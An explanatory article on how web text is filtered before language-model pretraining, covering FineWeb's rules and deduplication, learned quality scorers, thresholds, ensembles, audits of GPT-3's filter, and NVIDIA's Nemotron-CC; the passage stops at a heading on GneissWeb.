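# Filtering web training data for quality, grammar and disinformation

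## How web text is scored and filtered before training

A large language model first trains on a pretraining corpus, a huge body of text from which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Most of that text comes from the web, and much of the web is advertising, menus, copied pages and gibberish, so developers run the raw pages through a series of filters. The early filters are simple rules, while the later ones are scorers, small models that read a document and output a number for one property, such as grammar or educational value. Developers adopted scorers mainly to get more capable models from the same amount of training. Some now also use them to keep out falsehood and manipulation, which are harder to detect from the text.

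### From web page to training document

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the web since 2007 and publishes a new snapshot every month or two. Its October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, built the English corpus FineWeb from 96 of these snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, describes every step of that process and the experiments behind it.

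Text extraction separates a web page's main text from the menus, cookie notices and footers that a crawler stores with it as HTML. Common Crawl offers ready-made text versions, but these keep a lot of menu text, so the FineWeb team ran the raw HTML through trafilatura, an open-source extractor. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb* write-up, the ready-made text from one 2019 snapshot came to about 254 billion tokens and the trafilatura text to about 200 billion, and the model trained on the trafilatura text performed better.

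Next, a blocklist of web addresses removes adult sites, and a language identifier scores how likely the page is to be in English. FineWeb keeps pages that score 0.65 or more. If the club writes in Latvian, its article fails this test and joins the rejected pages from which Hugging Face later built FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus. The FineWeb2 documentation describes a second round of language identification, followed by separate deduplication and filtering for each language, with thresholds and word lists adapted to that language.

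The next rules count features of the text. Some check the number of words and look for very common words like "the"; others look for repeated lines and paragraphs. These rules left FineWeb with roughly 36 trillion tokens. Further rules come later in the pipeline, including three that the FineWeb team devised. These three remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they cut about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. The team rejected an older rule that drops every line without closing punctuation, which helped but removed around 30% of the tokens. None of these rules depends on what a page is about, so even a good poem or table of observing dates could fail them.

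The comet article may also appear almost word for word on several other sites. FineWeb finds such copies with MinHash, which compares short fingerprints instead of whole texts. The program lists every run of five consecutive words on a page, applies 112 hash functions to the list (each turns a run of words into an effectively random number), and records the smallest number from each function. If two pages share a fraction *s* of their five-word runs, each of the 112 numbers matches with probability *s*. FineWeb splits the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 56% for pages that are 70% similar, 77% at 75% and 98.8% at 85%. FineWeb keeps one page from each cluster of duplicates.

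Deduplicating each of the 96 snapshots separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced clearly better models than deduplicating them all together. The joint deduplication left 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived joint deduplication was worse training material than the nine tenths it removed, and contained more ads and keyword lists.

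Applying the remaining rules and masking email and IP addresses left FineWeb with 15 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* dataset card now lists more than 18.5 trillion. FineWeb was built without a quality scorer, whereas its subset FineWeb-Edu was selected by a scorer for educational value.

Most web documents are removed before quality scoring. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that starts with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules and language identification reduce these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication leaves 9.7 billion, so fewer than 4% of the documents reach the quality scorer.

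### Two ways to train a scorer

One way to train a scorer is to teach it to tell text that the developers already trust from random web pages. For Olmo 3, the trusted text consisted of instructions with answers, simple explanations from a Reddit forum and conversations with chatbots, and the comparison text was 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. The method follows that of DCLM, an earlier corpus that keeps the top 10% of pages by such a score. Both use fastText, a lightweight classifier that stores a learned list of numbers for each word or short phrase. It averages these lists over the page and uses the result to compute the probability that the page belongs with the trusted text.

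The score therefore measures how closely a page resembles the trusted text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that such filters improve models mostly by removing bad pages, rather than by making the corpus more like the trusted text. In some cases, a model trained on the filtered web text did better than one trained on the trusted text itself.

The other way is to write a description of the property, have a large language model (the teacher) rate a sample of documents against it, and train a small model to predict the ratings. FineWeb-Edu made this method popular with a scorer trained to predict Llama-3-70B's ratings of educational value from 0 to 5. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) gave their teacher models a description of about 8,000 words covering 18 properties. The small models they trained on the results use a prompt of about 800 tokens, because they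 learned the rest in training.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, see a weakness in each method. A scorer that learns from a teacher picks up the teacher's biases and mistakes, and it may do badly on text from sources outside its sample. When a scorer learns from trusted text, nobody knows whether that text was well chosen until someone has trained a language model on the filtered corpus. To check with less compute, they mix the candidate text into the last 10 billion tokens of a one-billion-parameter model's training and see whether its benchmark scores rise. This takes about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for training such a model on 100 billion tokens from scratch.

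Compute is also the reason the teacher does not rate the whole web. Wang and colleagues estimate that a scorer of the FineWeb-Edu type needs about 6,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, to score 15 trillion tokens. A fastText scorer needs 1,000 hours for the same text on a machine with 80 CPUs and no GPU. At about 1,000 tokens per document, 6,000 hours is about 400 GPU-hours per billion documents. The FineWeb-Edu scorer has 110 million parameters and its teacher has 70 billion, so if compute grows in proportion to size, the teacher would need roughly 250,000 GPU-hours per billion documents.

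Scorers that label many properties at once fall in between. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus from the company Essential AI, has labels in twelve categories. They come from a model with half a billion parameters, which was trained on labels from a model 64 times its size. Labelling 23.6 billion documents took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or 3,800 per billion documents. The largest propella-1 model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 10,300 per billion, though on different hardware.

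### Thresholds, errors and ablations

The filter discards documents that score below a chosen threshold. The threshold can be a fixed value, like 3 out of 5 for FineWeb-Edu, or a percentile, like DCLM's top 10%. The retention rate is the share of documents or tokens kept, and a small change in the threshold can change it a lot. At a threshold of 3, FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion tokens and discards 92% of FineWeb, while at 2 it keeps 5.4 trillion. Hugging Face found that thresholds above 3 further improved results on tests of knowledge but clearly hurt performance on two tests of everyday common sense.

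Every threshold produces false positives, which are acceptable documents that the filter removes, and false negatives, which are unwanted documents that it keeps. A false positive might be a dense legal analysis that gets a low educational score because it does not read like a lesson. Some papers swap the terms because they call a page good enough to keep a "positive". Raising the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and only a better scorer reduces both.

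Developers test a filter by running an ablation, in which they train otherwise identical models on differently filtered data and compare them. Penedo and colleagues used models with 1.71 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 28 billion tokens. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained two models for each version of the data, on different random samples. In total they trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 GPU-hours. Small ablations can still mislead. Wang and colleagues note that models trained on FineWeb-Edu score higher than those trained on FineWeb on one common-sense test after 8 billion tokens, but lower after 380 billion. Ablations are also limited to what their benchmarks cover. The FineWeb benchmarks test common sense and school and university knowledge, so they don't show whether a filter makes a model less likely to repeat propaganda.

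### Combining several scores

A single score leaves out much about a page. Idahl and colleagues point out that a page can rate high for educational value and still be out of date or full of sales talk. Many developers therefore use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several scorers into one decision, and they need a rule for when the scorers disagree.

An AND rule keeps a document only if it passes the threshold on every score, while an OR rule keeps it if it passes on any one. A product rule multiplies the scores and applies one threshold to the result, and a weighted sum weights each score before adding them. A less drastic method is to rank the documents, divide them into tiers and sample each tier at a different rate, so that the best text appears several times in training and the worst does not appear at all.

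The four pages in this example are invented, and each has education, grammar and accuracy scores from 0 to 1. AND keeps a page if all three scores reach 0.6, and OR keeps it if at least one does. The product of the scores must reach 0.1. The weighted sum must reach 0.6, with education counting for half and grammar and accuracy for a quarter each. The last column shows the result of ranking the pages by weighted sum and taking three copies of the top page, one of each middle page and none of the bottom one.

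| Page | Education | Grammar | Accuracy | AND | OR | Product | Weighted sum | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy lesson | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | keep | keep | 0.648, keep | 0.875, keep | 3 |
| Expert's misspelt forum reply | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | drop | keep | 0.180, keep | 0.575, drop | 1 |
| Well-written hoax | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | drop | keep | 0.072, drop | 0.650, keep | 1 |
| Club newsletter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | drop | drop | 0.125, keep | 0.500, drop | 0 |

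The weighted sum admits the hoax, because a high score for prose offsets a low one for truth, and rejects the accurate but misspelt reply. Multiplying the scores, as the filter for the Ukrainian language model Lapa does, has the opposite result, since one score near zero makes the whole product small. The outcome also depends on the threshold. A page with 0.6 on every score has a product of 0.216, and if the threshold were set there, only the astronomy lesson would pass.

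Developers can combine quality classifiers with AND, which keeps only text that all of them accept, or with OR, which keeps text that any of them accepts. AND gives the cleanest text but the least of it, and Wang and colleagues found that it consistently improved their models. OR suits a developer who is short of text and can tolerate more false negatives (low-quality text that the filter misses).

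Olmo 3 uses quality tiers at full scale. Its developers sorted the web text into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, so each page is ranked only against others on the same topic. In the paper's example, the training data leaves out the bottom 40% and includes the top 5% seven times. When the developers needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, repeating the best text worked better than using the top quarter once.

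Tiers also allow a fair comparison of scorers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sorted the same English corpus with each scorer and applied the same repetition schedule each time, so that only the ranking differed. The report's own scorer was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's.

### What a scorer can tell from the text alone

The accuracy score of 0.1 for the hoax in the table assumes that the scorer can recognise a hoax. How far this is possible depends on what the developer wants to keep out. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. A blogger who copies down the wrong date for an eclipse spreads misinformation. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads deliberately. Propaganda is content made to promote a political cause, and it may be true, false or selective; a ministry's accurate list of the bridges it has built can be propaganda.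 State media are news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. This definition includes public broadcasters whose editors are independent, so the label alone is weak evidence of whether a story is true.

Much of the evidence for these labels is outside the page. Only the publisher knows the intent behind it. Ownership is tied to the web address, which a blocklist can check, but a scorer that reads only the text cannot.

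Factual accuracy is hard to score because the text alone doesn't show whether a claim is true. Suppose that one copy of the comet article dates the last return of Halley's Comet to 1986 and another dates it to 1968. If the spelling, sentence structure and tone are identical, a grammar scorer rightly gives both the same mark. To tell them apart, a scorer must have learned the date in training. A fastText scorer has little room for such facts. It can learn which words are common on hoax sites, but a carefully written falsehood avoids those words, and an article that debunks the hoax uses many of them. A large teacher model has learned far more facts, though fewer about obscure subjects and none about events after its training, and the small scorer has to reproduce the teacher's judgments with a fraction of the parameters. Essential-Web does include a label for technical correctness, but the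 18 properties in propella-1 do not include factual accuracy.

A page's style can affect scores meant to measure something else. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar scorers rose by more. At a threshold of 3, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the scorer. Part of the rise may be deserved, since a clearer layout makes a page easier to learn from, and an automatic rewrite can alter more than the layout.

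Some of the filter's weaknesses come from its teacher model, Llama 3.1 70B. On 100 documents, the model's scores were on average 0.77 points higher than those of human raters with the same instructions. The sample was hard because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz drew it from the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting. They warn that people with an agenda could exploit these weaknesses to get their pages past the filter.

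## GPT-3's quality filter and what it measured

GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, learned mostly from web pages selected by a single quality score. A simple classifier, rather than a teacher model, produced the score by comparing each page with text that OpenAI already trusted. OpenAI did not release the classifier, but other researchers rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and found that news from reliable outlets scored no better than news from unreliable ones.

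### How the filter chose pages

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) started from 41 monthly batches of Common Crawl text. Their examples of good text came from Wikipedia, a set of books from the web, and WebText, which consists of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Unfiltered Common Crawl pages were the examples of ordinary text. Nobody rated individual pages, so the ordinary examples included some good ones.

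The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words on a page and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* shows that an ideal classifier of this kind would give a page the score *g* / (*g* + *w*), where *g* is the page's probability of appearing in the good text and *w* is its probability of appearing in the ordinary text. A page that is nine times as likely to appear in the good text scores 0.9, and a page with equal probabilities scores 0.5, however well written it is.

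OpenAI did not use a fixed threshold. It kept a page if

pareto(α) > 1 − score, with α = 9.

The left side is a new random number for each page, drawn from a distribution in which large numbers are rare. In NumPy, the software library that OpenAI used, the chance that this number exceeds *x* is (1 + *x*)⁻ᵅ. A page with score *s* therefore survives with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. For a score of 0.9 this is 1.1⁻⁹, or 42%. For 0.5 it is 2.6%, and for 0 it is 0.2%, or one page in 512.

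Low-scoring pages can still make up a large share of the filtered corpus because there are so many of them. Suppose a crawl holds 10,000 pages that score 0.9 and a million that score 0. The rule keeps about 4,240 of the first group and 1,950 of the second, so nearly a third of the surviving pages have the lowest possible score. Brown and colleagues wanted some of these pages so that the corpus would include text unlike their good examples. They set α to match the scores that the classifier gave to WebText.

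Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) puts the share discarded at about 98.7%. The open corpus *The Pile* (2021) reused the random rule with its own classifier and α = 3, which kept 24% of the pages; α = 9 would have kept 6%. Its developers chose α to get the amount of text they needed.

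The filtered pages made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. The mix also included the good examples. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web text. The only evidence Brown and colleagues report that the filter worked is that it improved the model's predictions on a range of other texts.

### Which school newspapers scored higher

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. They used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books and an open copy of WebText as examples of good text, and 240 million words from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot as ordinary text. The classifier told the two apart 91.7% of the time on text held back from training.

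"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" examined whose writing the quality filter favoured, which required text from authors whose circumstances could be looked up. It used 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, and linked the schools to census data by ZIP code. It then ran a regression on the average scores of 968 schools to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

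Schools scored higher if they were larger, or if they were in richer, more urban or better-educated areas. One percentage point of score went with any of the following:

- a 14-point rise in the share of the county's population that is urban
- a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students.

Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones. Together, these factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample covers only schools that used one website template.

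GPT-3's rule magnifies small differences in score. The regression puts a school in a fully urban county about 7 points above an otherwise similar school in a fully rural one. Under the rule, a page that scores 0.37 has a 1.2% chance of being kept, compared with 0.8% for a page that scores 0.30, so it is about one and a half times as likely to end up in the corpus.

Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. The comparison of schools does not control for topic, so part of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what the students chose to write about.

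### Whether the score tracked truth

If a quality score also measured factual reliability, developers could use it as an easy defence against misinformation. Gururangan and colleagues tested whether it does by scoring 9,900 articles from news outlets with high factual-reliability ratings in a published list and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings. They compared the two sets of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the point where two distributions differ most and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The result was 8.5% of the time (p = 0.085), above the usual 5% cut-off, so they found no statistically significant difference.

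The sample was large, so this result is not simply due to having too few articles. The p-value and the number of articles imply that the widest gap between the two distributions is about 2 percentage points. At any threshold, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would differ by at most about 2 points, which made the score nearly useless as a test of truth.

The ratings apply to outlets, and unreliable outlets also print many accurate stories, so comparing individual true and false articles might give a different result. But there is little reason to expect a classifier that only weighs words to do much better at telling those articles apart. The test also covers only professional-looking news. The filter may well have removed both false and true statements on badly written pages.

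The score did not match other human judgments of quality either. Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group scored about 70 points lower than essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and even lower than fan fiction.

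GPT-3 was prone to producing misinformation. Gururangan and colleagues write that this is to be expected from a filter that does not distinguish reliable from unreliable news, but they did not train any language models to test this.

### How the choice of good text changes the result

School newspapers are a narrow sample. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger part of the web in *AboutMe*, using websites' descriptions of themselves. They found 10.3 million sites with an "about" page in Common Crawl and picked one other page at random from each site. Software extracted each site's topic and location from its "about" page, along with whether an individual or an organisation ran it and, for individuals, roles such as "teacher" or "home inspector".

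Lucy and colleagues then ran ten filters on the random pages: the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, four other learned quality scores, a set of simple rules and four language identifiers. Since developers use different thresholds, the researchers looked at which pages survive if a learned filter keeps only the top 10%, and which disappear if it removes only the bottom 10%. If a filter's scores did not depend on topic, it would keep about 10% of the pages on every topic in the first case and remove about 10% in the second. The table gives the topics with the most extreme figures for four classifiers that differ only in the examples of good text used to train them.

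| Good examples | Used for | Topic kept most (top 10%) | Topic removed most (bottom 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages, books | GPT-3 | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Reddit-linked pages | The Pile | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | LLaMA (Meta) | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia | Part of several mixes | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning and other services, 22% |

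The classifiers filtered largely by topic. They favored news whenever the good examples included pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia, many of which are news stories. The same pattern appeared across occupations. The GPT-3 filter kept 38% of the pages from correspondents' sites in the strict scenario and removed 33% of those from home inspectors' sites in the lenient one. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

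A filter's results depend on its method as well as its training examples. One of the filters scored pages by how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia could predict them. Its ranking of topics correlated only weakly (0.38) with that of the classifier trained on Wikipedia.

Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations' pages to do better than individuals' pages, since organisations can afford editors, but nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often, even within the same topic. These pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Location mattered most for the language identifiers. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because some of the pages mixed English with another language.

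### The case against learned filters, and why developers adopted them

Some developers had rejected learned quality filters before these audits appeared. DeepMind decided against one for its model Gopher because, as *Scaling Language Models* (2021) explains, a classifier trained on "gold" text such as Wikipedia could favour certain groups and erase dialects, or the speech of particular social groups, from the corpus. It 
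instead used simple rules, such as requiring a page to have between 50 and 100,000 words and to contain at least two of eight very common English words. It also decided against ranking pages by how well an existing model predicts them, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), the team behind the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, took the same position in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They used a learned model to identify languages but not to judge quality, an approach they call "neutral filtering", and obtained five trillion tokens of English. Models trained on this text alone outperformed models trained on The Pile and matched GPT-3 for the same amount of compute, so a learned quality score was not needed to reach GPT-3's level.

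The Allen Institute for AI followed both teams when it built a corpus of three trillion tokens. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) object even to the term "quality filter", because they consider the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological". They combined Gopher's rules with one that removes paragraphs without closing punctuation, which improved their models in ablations. The rules did not change the proportions of more and less Wikipedia-like pages, which suggests that rules and learned scores detect different problems.

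Simple rules make it easier to see why a page was rejected, but they also favour some subjects over others. When Lucy and colleagues applied Gopher's rules, the filter removed 47% of the pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% of those from sites about law. Shop pages that consist mostly of pictures and product names often fail because they have few ordinary sentences.

Gao raised a more practical objection, that strict filtering can make models worse. He filtered Common Crawl with GPT-3's random rule at six strengths, discarding between 41% and 93% of the pages, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of each result. Average accuracy on 13 tests rose at first and then fell. Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The strictest filters select pages that superficially resemble the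 good examples, and lose other useful text. For instance, the share of book-like pages dropped sharply once the filter discarded more than about 60% of pages.

Many developers nevertheless adopted learned filters because of later ablations. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM, a fastText classifier beat every other type of filter tested. The developers tried GPT-3's mix as the classifier's examples of good text, but chose instructions and Reddit explanations instead. The Allen Institute for AI also switched to learned filters, and *Olmo 3* relies on a learned quality score.

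Changing the examples of good text also changed which pages the filters rated highly. GPT-3's filter had favoured news. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the most extreme scores from a DCLM-type classifier and concluded that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles as low quality because they are not written as questions and answers.

Benchmark gains also depend on how closely the good examples resemble the benchmark. For *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, researchers at Apple and Oxford trained small models on web text filtered with five sets of good examples, then tested them on school science questions. The models scored highest when the good examples were questions from that same benchmark.

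The advantage of filtering may also shrink as compute grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the text many times. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions than with the raw text. But models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better with the raw text than with any filtered version, including the DCLM version, which kept 2.1% of the tokens. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that raw text could give better results from about 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly three million times what GPT-3 used.

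They measured how well the models predict text from cleaner corpora, which is weak evidence of whether a model repeats falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that some data could still do harm, such as false content that looks identical to high-quality text. They did not find large amounts of such content in Common Crawl.

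## Nemotron-CC and GneissWeb, which combine several classifiers to keep more text

By 2024, two of the best-known filters for English web text, those behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, each discarded about nine tenths of the text they scored. That left enough for a short training run, but some developers were training on 15 trillion tokens, and their models would have read the same pages many times. NVIDIA and IBM responded with two larger corpora, Nemotron-CC and GneissWeb, which combine several scorers and can keep a page even if some of them score it low. Models trained on Nemotron-CC matched those trained on DCLM, and Nemotron-CC has about four times as much distinct text. GneissWeb improved on FineWeb, the corpus it started from, but not on DCLM. Neither company tested whether the text it kept was true.

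### The two filters they started from

*DataComp-LM* describes DCLM's fastText classifier, which was trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were instructions and Reddit explanations, used as examples of good text, and half were random web pages that had already passed a set of simple rules.

The developers compared filters mainly by a "Core" score, the average accuracy on 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 with no quality scorer. The score rose to 30.2 with the fastText filter and to 28.6 when a language model judged whether each page was helpful. It fell to 26.1 when pages were ranked by their links, as search engines do.

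In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, performance depended a lot on the examples of good text and on the threshold. The table also gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects on which guessing scores 25%.

| Examples of good text | Share of pages kept | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
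| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3's mix | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Using other examples of good text lowered the Core score by up to 6.3 points, while doubling the share of pages kept lowered it by 2.3. On a broader set of 53 tests, keeping 15% of pages did as well as keeping 10%. The developers did not have the resources to measure properly how much scores vary between identical runs, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

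They also chose the 10% threshold under conditions that favour strict filters. Each model could draw on a pool of raw text 57 times the size of its training budget. The whole pipeline, including the rules and deduplication, keeps about 1.6% of raw text. That is enough to fill about 90% of the training budget (57 × 1.6% ≈ 0.9), so strict filtering caused almost no repetition.

The DCLM team also compared their corpus with FineWeb-Edu, which keeps pages with an educational score of at least 3 out of 5. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 280 billion tokens from each corpus. The DCLM model scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for the FineWeb-Edu model.

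### Why NVIDIA wanted to keep more

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, point out that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu contain much less unique text than their token counts suggest. Their developers removed duplicates only within separate portions of the crawl, so about 80% of the remaining tokens are near-copies of other text in the same corpus. Su and colleagues put the unique text at 1 trillion tokens for DCLM and 0.2 trillion for FineWeb-Edu. By comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens.

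The number of unique tokens is an imperfect measure of a corpus, however, because people tend to copy good pages more often. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Fang, Pouransari and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens from DCLM. A model trained on a random sample, in which widely copied pages were more likely to appear, scored 42.2% on MMLU. A model trained on a sample taken after removing all near-duplicates scored 28.5%.

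Su and colleagues also suspected that each classifier was missing good documents. They ran both on a Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. Together, the classifiers selected 11.4 million documents, but only 10% of these were in both selections. DCLM's classifier rejected 78% of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's selected, and FineWeb-Edu's rejected 84% of those that DCLM's selected. In a larger sample, the two classifiers kept 8% and 11% of the text. If their choices were unrelated, about 5% of their combined selection would overlap, so the actual overlap is only about twice what chance would produce.

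The scorers selected different kinds of pages. Dictionaries, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and NASA's website were among the most common sources in FineWeb-Edu's selection, while DCLM's selection had more pages from LiveJournal, the film database IMDb and a fan fiction site. This difference alone does not show that both selections are good, since one scorer could be wrong.

The older rule-based filters, together with a filter that removes text unlike Wikipedia and books, also discarded 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's scorer rated 3 or higher. Su and colleagues therefore tried applying the rules only to pages with lower scores. In a test with 8-billion-parameter models, this gave an MMLU score of 57.5%, compared with 54.1% when the rules applied to every page and 55.5% when they applied to none. The average on the other tests hardly changed.

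### How Nemotron-CC scores and sorts pages

Nemotron-CC uses three classifiers, including DCLM's. NVIDIA built the other two much like FineWeb-Edu's, from the same 460,000 sample pages, but with ratings from Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-4 340B. NVIDIA left out FineWeb-Edu's classifier for licensing reasons, because it was trained on Llama 3's ratings.

A probability from fastText and a rating from 0 to 5 are not directly comparable, so Su and colleagues convert both into ranks. For each score, they sort all pages and divide them into 20 equal groups, numbered from 0 for the worst 5% to 19 for the best. A page's final score is the highest of its three group numbers. For example, if DCLM's classifier puts a forum answer in group 19 and the educational scorers put it in groups 9 and 11, its final score is 19.

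Taking the highest score means that a page passes a threshold if any one of the three scorers rates it high enough. This enlarges the top group, which holds 12.6% of all tokens. A page gets a final score of 6 or less only if all three scorers put it in their bottom 35%, and just 9.2% of tokens fall that low. One scorer's mistake is also enough to admit a page, so a hoax written like a textbook could fail with DCLM's classifier and still enter the top group through an educational scorer.

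To find out how useful each group was, Su and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already read 900 billion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, with 34% of the new text from the group under test. They repeated this for each of the 20 groups. The top group clearly gave the best results, but groups 12 to 18, which hold more than half the tokens, performed about equally. The final score therefore identifies the best text well and says little about differences in the middle. NVIDIA merged the groups into five quality levels:

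| Quality level | Groups | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 | 20.4% |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 | 9.2% |

NVIDIA also had a language model, Mistral NeMo 12B, rewrite some of the text. The model turned high-quality pages into summaries, lists of facts, and question-and-answer pairs, and rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia. This added 1.9 trillion tokens to the original 4.4 trillion.

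Nobody checked the rewritten text for factual accuracy. Replacing low-quality pages with rewrites raised the average test score by 1.5 points but lowered MMLU from 48.2% to 47.1%, and Su and colleagues say that such drops may be a sign that rewriting introduced misinformation. Rewriting can also preserve false claims from badly written pages that a quality filter might have removed, and present them in the style of an encyclopaedia entry.

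### What happened in short and long training runs

For the short runs, Su and colleagues trained each 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The corpus being tested supplied 73% of the text, and the rest was the same mix of books, papers, code and other sources in every run.

| Corpus | Total tokens (trillions) | Unique original tokens (trillions) | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
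| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 2 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 42.4 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 3.8 | 1.0 | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, all | 6.3 | 4.4 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.1 | 0.6 | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The full Nemotron-CC corpus did about as well as DCLM, and its high-quality part did clearly better. But nearly half of that part consists of generated questions and answers, which look much like test questions, so the improvement may not come entirely from the classifiers.

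A separate ablation compared the scorers without the generated text. The combined filter labelled 25% of tokens as high quality, against 11% for DCLM's classifier and 8% for FineWeb-Edu's scorer. It also had the best average on nine tests other than MMLU, at 59.4, against 58.4 for DCLM and 59.0 for FineWeb-Edu. Its lead over DCLM depends on Social IQA, a test of everyday social reasoning with three options per question. The model trained on DCLM's selection scored 33.9% on that test, about what guessing would give, while the model for the combined filter scored 45.7%. Without Social IQA, DCLM's classifier leads by 61.5 to 61.1. Overall, the combined filter seems to have kept more than twice as much text as either of the others without clearly reducing accuracy.

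NVIDIA's long training run used 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The first 9 trillion tokens included web text of medium quality or better, and the last 6 trillion used only high-quality web text. Even the looser first phase left out the two lowest quality levels, which hold 30% of the original tokens.

The finished model scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on the same number of tokens. Its average over ten tests was only slightly higher, at 64.7 against 64.2, and Llama was ahead on six of the ten. The two models also differ in the other half of their training data and in how their developers trained them. A second 15-trillion-token run with DCLM in place of Nemotron-CC would have tested the filter better, but NVIDIA did not report one.

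### GneissWeb's filters for different subjects

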